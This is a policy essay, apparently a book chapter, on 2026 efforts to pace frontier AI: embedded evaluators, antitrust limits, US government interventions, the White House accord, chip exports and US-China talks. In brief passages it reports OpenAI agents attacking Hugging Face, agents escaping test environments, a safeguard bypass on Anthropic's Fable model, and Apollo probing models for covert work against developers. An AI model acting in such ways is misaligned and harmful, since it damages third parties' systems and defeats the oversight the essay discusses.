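| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six | Company laptops, offices and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask to remove a few kinds of information, and METR can say so |
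| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six, for four months | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms for the summer pilot, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives those for METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic can ask METR to leave out customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. It has encouraged its staff to talk to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

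OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. Altman had offered employee-like access, but OpenAI gives each group the access its particular assessment needs. Apollo is testing whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

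Anthropic came closer to what it had promised, though Mowshowitz thinks it too stopped short of full employee-like access, which he attributes to the need to protect intellectual property. Reuters reported that companies fear evaluators might take secrets to a rival. That fear is reasonable, since the same few groups work for several companies, but it also gives companies a respectable excuse to hide embarrassing information. METR's right to say publicly that Anthropic has removed something therefore matters almost as much as METR's access.

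Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expected the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

Another problem is that some evaluators depend on the company for business. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant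 business with.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could check whether both were keeping to an agreed pace. It has already published an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. But the companies haven't agreed on a pace, and OpenAI has brought in its evaluators to examine safeguards.

### Why a few executives can't simply agree

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis have all said that AI could be catastrophic and spoken in favour of slowing down. They can easily reach one another, so a private meeting might seem enough for them to agree to do it.

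The most immediate obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give companies only partial protection.

Companies face much less antitrust risk when they only share safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies that sharing technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. A similar statement about AI might let OpenAI warn Anthropic about a way agents escape from test environments, but it wouldn't necessarily let the two companies agree on when to train or release their next models.

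This partly explains why executives disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

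Lawyers disagree about whether existing antitrust law would allow a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that existing law protects them. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their legal position harder by asking to slow down. In his view, they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let the delays follow from those.

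Bergmayer's advice seems safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because a company can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for pacing is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. Lawrence might reply that companies can't sell to customers who have died, but a careful company lawyer would want a stronger defence.

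Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". General guidance was scarce, because the antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central.

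Antitrust law makes it difficult for rivals to reach a firm agreement to slow down, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, even if it has seen a rival do so and hopes others will follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the autumn, and the law doesn't explain why Google announced nothing similar.

Neither a waiver nor a meeting between chief executives would solve the problem of secrecy. Each executive could describe his company's released models accurately without mentioning a stronger one still in training.

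An agreement must also include everyone who could take the lead. In September Alberto Romero wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A pact between those two might have looked sufficient then, but by late November Google had one of the best models, along with the money and technology to overtake them both. Meta's leader had already declined to take part.

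China presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. American companies can gain that much time by slowing down alone only if their lead over China is at least as long. Otherwise, China has to slow down too, or the United States has to widen its lead.

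Amodei proposes talks with Beijing, but he also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. In November he and OpenAI backed three bills to tighten export controls, according to The Business Times. These measures may gain time, but they also make it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss the call for restraint as a way of keeping China behind. The state-run *Global Times* did so in September, accusing the United States of using regulation to preserve its dominance, Romero reported.

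### Safety measure or cartel?

American critics made a similar accusation against the companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said the request for an antitrust exemption was a pretext for building a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation would keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of commercially aligned companies write the rules.

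The suspicion is plausible. If the leading companies agreed to train their next models more slowly, each could sell its current model for longer and spend less on replacing it. A start-up would meanwhile have to pay for audits and evaluators that its larger rivals could easily afford.

Amodei's proposals don't look much like an attempt to shelter Anthropic, however. According to Mowshowitz, he wants any federal law to be a floor, leaving states free to regulate more strictly in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies that comply from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite on both counts. The 60 to 90 day wait would also most disadvantage the company with the best model and give its competitors a chance to catch up.

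Gomez's objection applies better to OpenAI's November proposal, in which laboratories would agree on limits among themselves using a measure that OpenAI chose. An independent regulator could answer this objection by setting the thresholds and publishing its reasons. Ferguson's objection is strongest against the broad exemption. A narrower exemption that allowed only agreements a federal agency had approved and could revoke would weaken it considerably.

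Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Under Amodei's plan, a company could still build such a system after passing the required tests and waiting periods. Casar's ban would face the same questions as OpenAI's limit about where to set the threshold and how to measure it.

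## The United States government under Donald Trump

Rival companies risk an antitrust case if they agree to slow down, but the federal government could order all of them to slow down at once. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe far more than one company's restraint does. The Trump administration showed in June 2026 that it could get a frontier model taken off the market within hours. But it hasn't used its powers to slow development, and its policy has changed so often that companies can't easily predict it.

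### From safety reports to winning the race

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American dominance in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, and in July the administration published a plan called *Winning the Race*.

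The reversal was incomplete. The administration kept the institute that Biden's officials had set up to test frontier models, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and asked it to look for threats to national security.

Policy moved back towards oversight in 2026, after frontier models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) called this a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to impede AI. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, after technology executives had gathered for the signing. The order states, according to the law firm Pillsbury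 (2026), that it creates no mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

### Two interventions in June 2026

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, to selected organisations. On 12 June, the US government sent it a letter forbidding it to let any foreign national use either model without permission. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the ban covered its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Unlike the later pauses, which the companies announced themselves, the suspension of Fable 5 resulted from a government order.

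| Models | What the government did | Legal basis | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required a licence for use by any foreign national | Export control law, on a disputed reading | 12 to 30 June, with some access to Mythos from 26 June | Anthropic promised to deter security risks and work with officials on standards for future models |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit it to customers the administration had approved | None. OpenAI agreed to the request | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI released it generally after further government tests |

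*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides of the disagreement over how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round the model's safeguards that made a cyberweapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

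The government's legal argument was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also treated answering a foreigner's question as exporting the model, although the user never receives the model's weights and the Commerce Department has generally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of its answers. A Biden-era rule that put model weights on the list of controlled goods would have given officials a firmer basis for at least part of the order, but the Trump administration repealed it in May 2025.

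A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which left other developers unsure how far the power extends.

OpenAI was more accommodating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had raised concerns about GPT-5.6. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI restricted the model and sent technical staff to Washington while CAISI ran more tests. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

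OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to. The June order created a voluntary system, but Kessler was telling companies what might happen if they didn't take part.

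These interventions delayed sales and may have given people who defend computer networks a little more time, but neither stopped the company from training its next model. They show that the administration will restrict AI when it fears an immediate cyberattack, but not that it will restrain the race.

### The price of refusing the Pentagon

The order came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wouldn't let the armed forces use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument, since a private supplier would otherwise decide which lawful operations an elected government could carry out.

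When the talks failed in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* noted that the label could limit Claude's use across federal agencies. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In June, Hegseth wrote that each day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever".

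Other companies could see that the penalty for refusing went well beyond losing a contract. Google made its own deal with the Pentagon in April, the month after the designation, though it had been moving back towards military work for over a year. The penalty also made the next dispute harder to settle, because Anthropic had reason to suspect a grudge when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Co-founder Tom Brown reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

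Anthropic was wealthy enough to refuse. Investors valued it at $965 billion in its last funding round before the June order (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), and at far more when it listed its shares in November. A start-up that depended on federal contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

The dispute was about how the military could use a model, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company that only slowed down. But a company thinking of withholding a model the Pentagon wanted would have to consider that it might be treated similarly.

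### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

When Amodei and his rivals called for pacing in September, Trump largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Axios reported that he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he invited the companies to the White House, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

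The result was a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists those who signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company undertook to do four things:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems.
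2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and see that the company acts on them.

The first step covers models still in training, so unlike the June order, it might catch a failure during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

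But the accord has no penalties, and Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves, which could let a careful company influence a careless one, but could also let the careless one keep the standards low. An independent committee of directors is also a weaker check at SpaceX and Meta, because at each company one man controls most of the votes that elect directors.

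The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until Congress does so, consumer protection law is probably the most likely means of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never arranged one would be taking a legal risk. The commission could not use this power against a company that arranged a weak audit and described it accurately.

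OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators and said they fulfill the accord. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", which he never said of Amodei's plan to slow down. He could support the accord without changing Meta's pace, because it calls for every company to inspect its work but doesn't call for a slowdown.

### Jay Clayton and a divided administration

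On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists the other three as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

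Clayton is a more promising choice than his present job suggests. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he supervised the stockbrokers' regulator on which Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own self-regulatory organisation. As head of intelligence, he can also see secret evidence about how close Chinese companies are to American ones, while outsiders have to guess.

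But Stan notes that the force has no statutory authority. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* reports that in mid-October the force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If a company doesn't report an incident, Clayton will have to ask another agency to act, using powers Congress created for another purpose. The force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due in February 2027.

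Its members may find it hard to agree on what to recommend. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Bessent helped develop a plan for a standards body but says the country can't pause. Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Michael's department has been in court with one of the companies that signed the accord.

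In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that officials defended deregulation in public but admitted in private that a completely hands-off policy was untenable. The president has acted in ways that support both positions, so a company planning a year ahead has to guess which one he will favor when its next model is ready.

### Chips and the head of Nvidia

The administration's main reason for refusing to slow down is that the United States must stay ahead of China. If the administration held firmly to that aim, it would presumably be strict about selling China the chips that AI companies need, but its policy on those sales has gone back and forth.

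In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months and met Trump in the Oval Office. Within days the company said that the administration was changing course, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, according to Sims's *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration tightened its controls again. Bessent's Treasury Department helped draft the new curbs, according to The Straits Times'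 *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Huang makes a serious argument for selling some chips. He says that Chinese companies cut off from American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that the revenue will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Officials might therefore sell older chips and withhold the newest without contradicting themselves. But that distinction doesn't explain why they banned the H20 and then allowed the same chip three months later.

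Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after news reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible chip smuggling, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. On 17 November Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him six days later.

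Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to Nvidia's directors and "convinced them", according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, drawing on Reuters, reported that Vance had also contacted board members and that Trump owns Nvidia shares. Nvidia said the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang after talks with him and considered advice from senior officials. The government intervened in all these accounts, but only the directors know how much its pressure mattered.

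Trump said he had confirmed with the attorney general that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). He also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls. His judgement about Huang may be sound, but he gave it while inquiries into possible foreign spying and export violations were still open. In June his administration had barred foreigners from using Fable, an AI model, because of a flaw whose seriousness was disputed. Officials may have had good secret evidence in both cases, but judging by what they disclosed, they demanded much less certainty that Huang posed no risk than that Fable posed none.

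Trump openly gave one of his reasons, saying the board had been easier to persuade once the share price started falling. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market value on the day Huang returned. A serious slowdown in AI would probably lower many technology companies' share prices, and a president who reacted this way to one company's fall might not tolerate that for long.

### The case for pressing on

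The administration may still be right to refuse a slowdown. Its best argument is that American law binds only companies within American reach. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, much of the danger would remain, and an authoritarian state might end up with the most capable systems.

A rough calculation shows how soon a mandatory delay could end the American lead. Suppose Congress adopts Amodei's 90-day wait before a company can use a new model to build the next one. By the formula in the previous chapter, American capability would then double about every 5.7 months instead of every four. If Chinese companies kept doubling every four months, they would close a six-month gap in about twenty months and a twelve-month gap in a little over three years. Officials are right that the rule would eventually end the American lead, but they would have some time to negotiate with Beijing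 first.

The comparison also assumes that Chinese companies could keep up the faster pace, which depends partly on how many chips they can buy. Tighter export controls would make it safer for the United States to slow down. The administration weakens its own argument that slowing down is too risky when it lets China buy better chips.

Its other argument is that early rules could entrench the largest companies, a concern about regulatory capture that critics also raised about Hassabis's plan. Officials could also choose the wrong tests while researchers are still learning which dangers matter. People who distrust this administration have another reason to hesitate, because the officials who blacklisted Anthropic would hold any power to block models.

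These are good reasons to write narrow rules and let courts review them, but weaker reasons to have almost no rules, because the administration intervened anyway. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that it was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Large companies may well cope best with that system too, since Anthropic could send a co-founder to negotiate with the commerce secretary and OpenAI could send its experts to Washington for a week.

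More competition also may not make the race safer. Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, all of them may race less hard, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A government that wants many competitors therefore has a greater need for a common limit on speed.

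### How its commitments hold up

The accord specifies who should check a company's models but not how safe the models must be, and it contains no concrete commitment to slow down. The June order was more precise about timing, allowing up to 30 days for review. It accurately stated that it created no licensing requirement, but it did not protect Anthropic from an older licensing power.

The administration has given up little for the sake of restraint. The summer's interventions cost Anthropic and OpenAI sales. The government itself would lose at least some revenue and goodwill by refusing to sell chips to China, and it dropped its first ban on those sales after three months.

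No Chinese company has yet taken the lead, so nobody knows how the administration would react if one did. Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that the Chinese wouldn't pause, so a Chinese breakthrough would make him less willing to hold American companies back.

Courts offer rivals only limited reassurance. A company can sue if the government restricts it unlawfully, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation. Suing a government for doing too little is far harder, and nobody can sue a president for ignoring a voluntary accord, so firmer commitments have to come from legislators.

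### Congress and the states

The Democrats won control of Congress in November and will have their widest majorities in decades, according to The Standard's *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*. They take over in January and have promised to investigate Trump's part in Huang's return. Some Republicans are uneasy too. After the reinstatement, John Thune, who leads the party in the Senate, promised strong export controls.

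The Business Times reported that legislators were trying to add three export bills to the annual defence bill, which must pass before the end of 2026. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, and another would restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy. The third would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, which would take away some of the discretion Trump has used freely. All three bills are meant to protect the American lead, and none limits how fast American companies can develop AI.

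Safety legislation is more likely than it was before the election, but Trump has two years left and can veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did after he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. That bill funded soldiers' pay, and a bill that slowed down the country's most valuable industry would have far less support.

Some states already have laws that don't depend on who is president. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. California law already largely requires the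 incident reporting that Clayton's force asks of companies.

The administration has tried to weaken state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York can therefore still fine companies that hide an accident or ignore their own safety policies, though neither state's law limits how fast a company develops its next model.

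## China under Xi Jinping and the talks with Washington

American officials and executives often cite China as a reason they can't slow down. Whether they are right depends largely on Xi Jinping, who has led the Communist Party since 2012 and has no fixed date for leaving office. Xi regularly says that AI must stay under human control. His government regulates chatbots more closely than Washington does, but its main AI rules don't limit how capable Chinese companies' models can be.

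### What Beijing controls

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and had to be "safe, reliable and controllable". At the same session he called for a concentrated effort to master advanced chips and basic software. He didn't suggest that either goal might have to wait for the other.

Chinese regulation mostly concerns what AI says and does in public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. To test its model under a 2024 technical standard, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

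The 2023 measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a larger model and use it internally to design the next one without triggering these rules. Amodei's proposed speed limit targets that kind of internal use.

Officials have also loosened rules that threatened to hold the industry back. An early draft of the 2023 measures required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. In the final version, officials asked companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing tends to tighten control over technology when it feels strong and relax it when the economy is weak or China seems to be behind. If they are right, Beijing is unlikely to restrain its laboratories while they trail American ones.

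Beijing acknowledges the danger of losing control of AI. Chinese standards officials covered it in a September 2025 framework, but companies don't have to follow that framework. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*.

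Xi could stop a Chinese company if he wanted to. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have raised at least $34 billion. An American president could not have stopped Anthropic's offering so easily.

### Chips, factories and open models

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, is meant to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. At a conference on the programme in early December, the industry ministry valued the core AI sector at over 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion). More than 30% of large industrial companies were using AI in production, and the ministry planned to focus on high-performance chips and basic algorithms, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*.

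Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips, even if that means having fewer good ones for a while. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that there are few Chinese orders for the stronger H200 because China is trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said China was "many years behind" in chips. Bessent has a political interest in showing that American controls work, but if he is right about the orders, Chinese laboratories are going without computing power they could have bought.

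Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish the weights of many of their best models. This wins them users abroad and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. It also limits what any later agreement could achieve, because Beijing can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. But anyone can test a published model, so outsiders can measure its capabilities more easily than those of an unreleased model at OpenAI or Google.

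Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Is Beijing racing towards human-level AI?

Specialists disagree about this, partly because the state and the companies seem to want different things. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has said AGI is only a step towards superintelligence. Government plans, by contrast, are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services.

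In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members said China was racing towards AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University replied in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was taking part.

William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that Americans may be looking for the wrong kind of race. They described state-backed work on general AI that learns from robots, industry and city life, rather than from text alone. The industry ministry's December plans support this account a little, since they include research on brain-inspired AI and on "world models", which predict how physical surroundings change.

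Translation adds to the uncertainty. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or AI with many uses. An analyst who expects a race will read it as artificial general intelligence.

The evidence on chips fits an ambitious industrial policy better than a sprint to AGI. If Beijing thought AGI was two years away and that whoever got there first would dominate the world, it would probably tell its companies to buy every H200 they could. But it could still be preparing for a longer race, and it could change its mind quickly if it saw an American company pull ahead.

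Even if China is not sprinting ahead on AI, influential Chinese scientists oppose slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on the national advisory committee on AI, responded to Amodei and Altman that "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked AI strategy institute, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also recommended mandatory incident reporting, according to The Free Press Journal.

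Neither man speaks for Xi, and neither was complacent about the technology. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He warned that companies may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits they set for it. Gao's exception could cover some of the systems Amodei worries about most, so the two sides might agree on which systems are dangerous before they agree on how fast to develop AI.

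### Three meetings and their two accounts

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their governments described the results differently each time.

| Meeting | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI | What was left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The fact sheet led with strategic stability and trade | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Its date, agenda and members |
| Washington, September | A "super intelligence" dialogue, meeting next by November, and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, meeting next in November, and an incident channel | What counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |
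| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in military decisions that AI makes | AI must always remain under human control | Any joint text, definitions or means of checking |

After the Beijing meeting, China's foreign ministry announced the plan for a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had presented the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

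The September statements were much closer to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The two governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after China published its statement, its foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

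The incident channel is the most practical result of the three meetings, but neither government has said when it would use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that the public statements don't identify who will staff the channel.

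The Hugging Face attack shows why the threshold for alerts matters. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Because Hugging Face is a private American company, Washington could have decided that the attack didn't qualify, and Beijing would have heard nothing through the channel, even though the next such swarm might reach Chinese computers. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because a warning would reveal to its rival what its own models can do and how badly it controls them.

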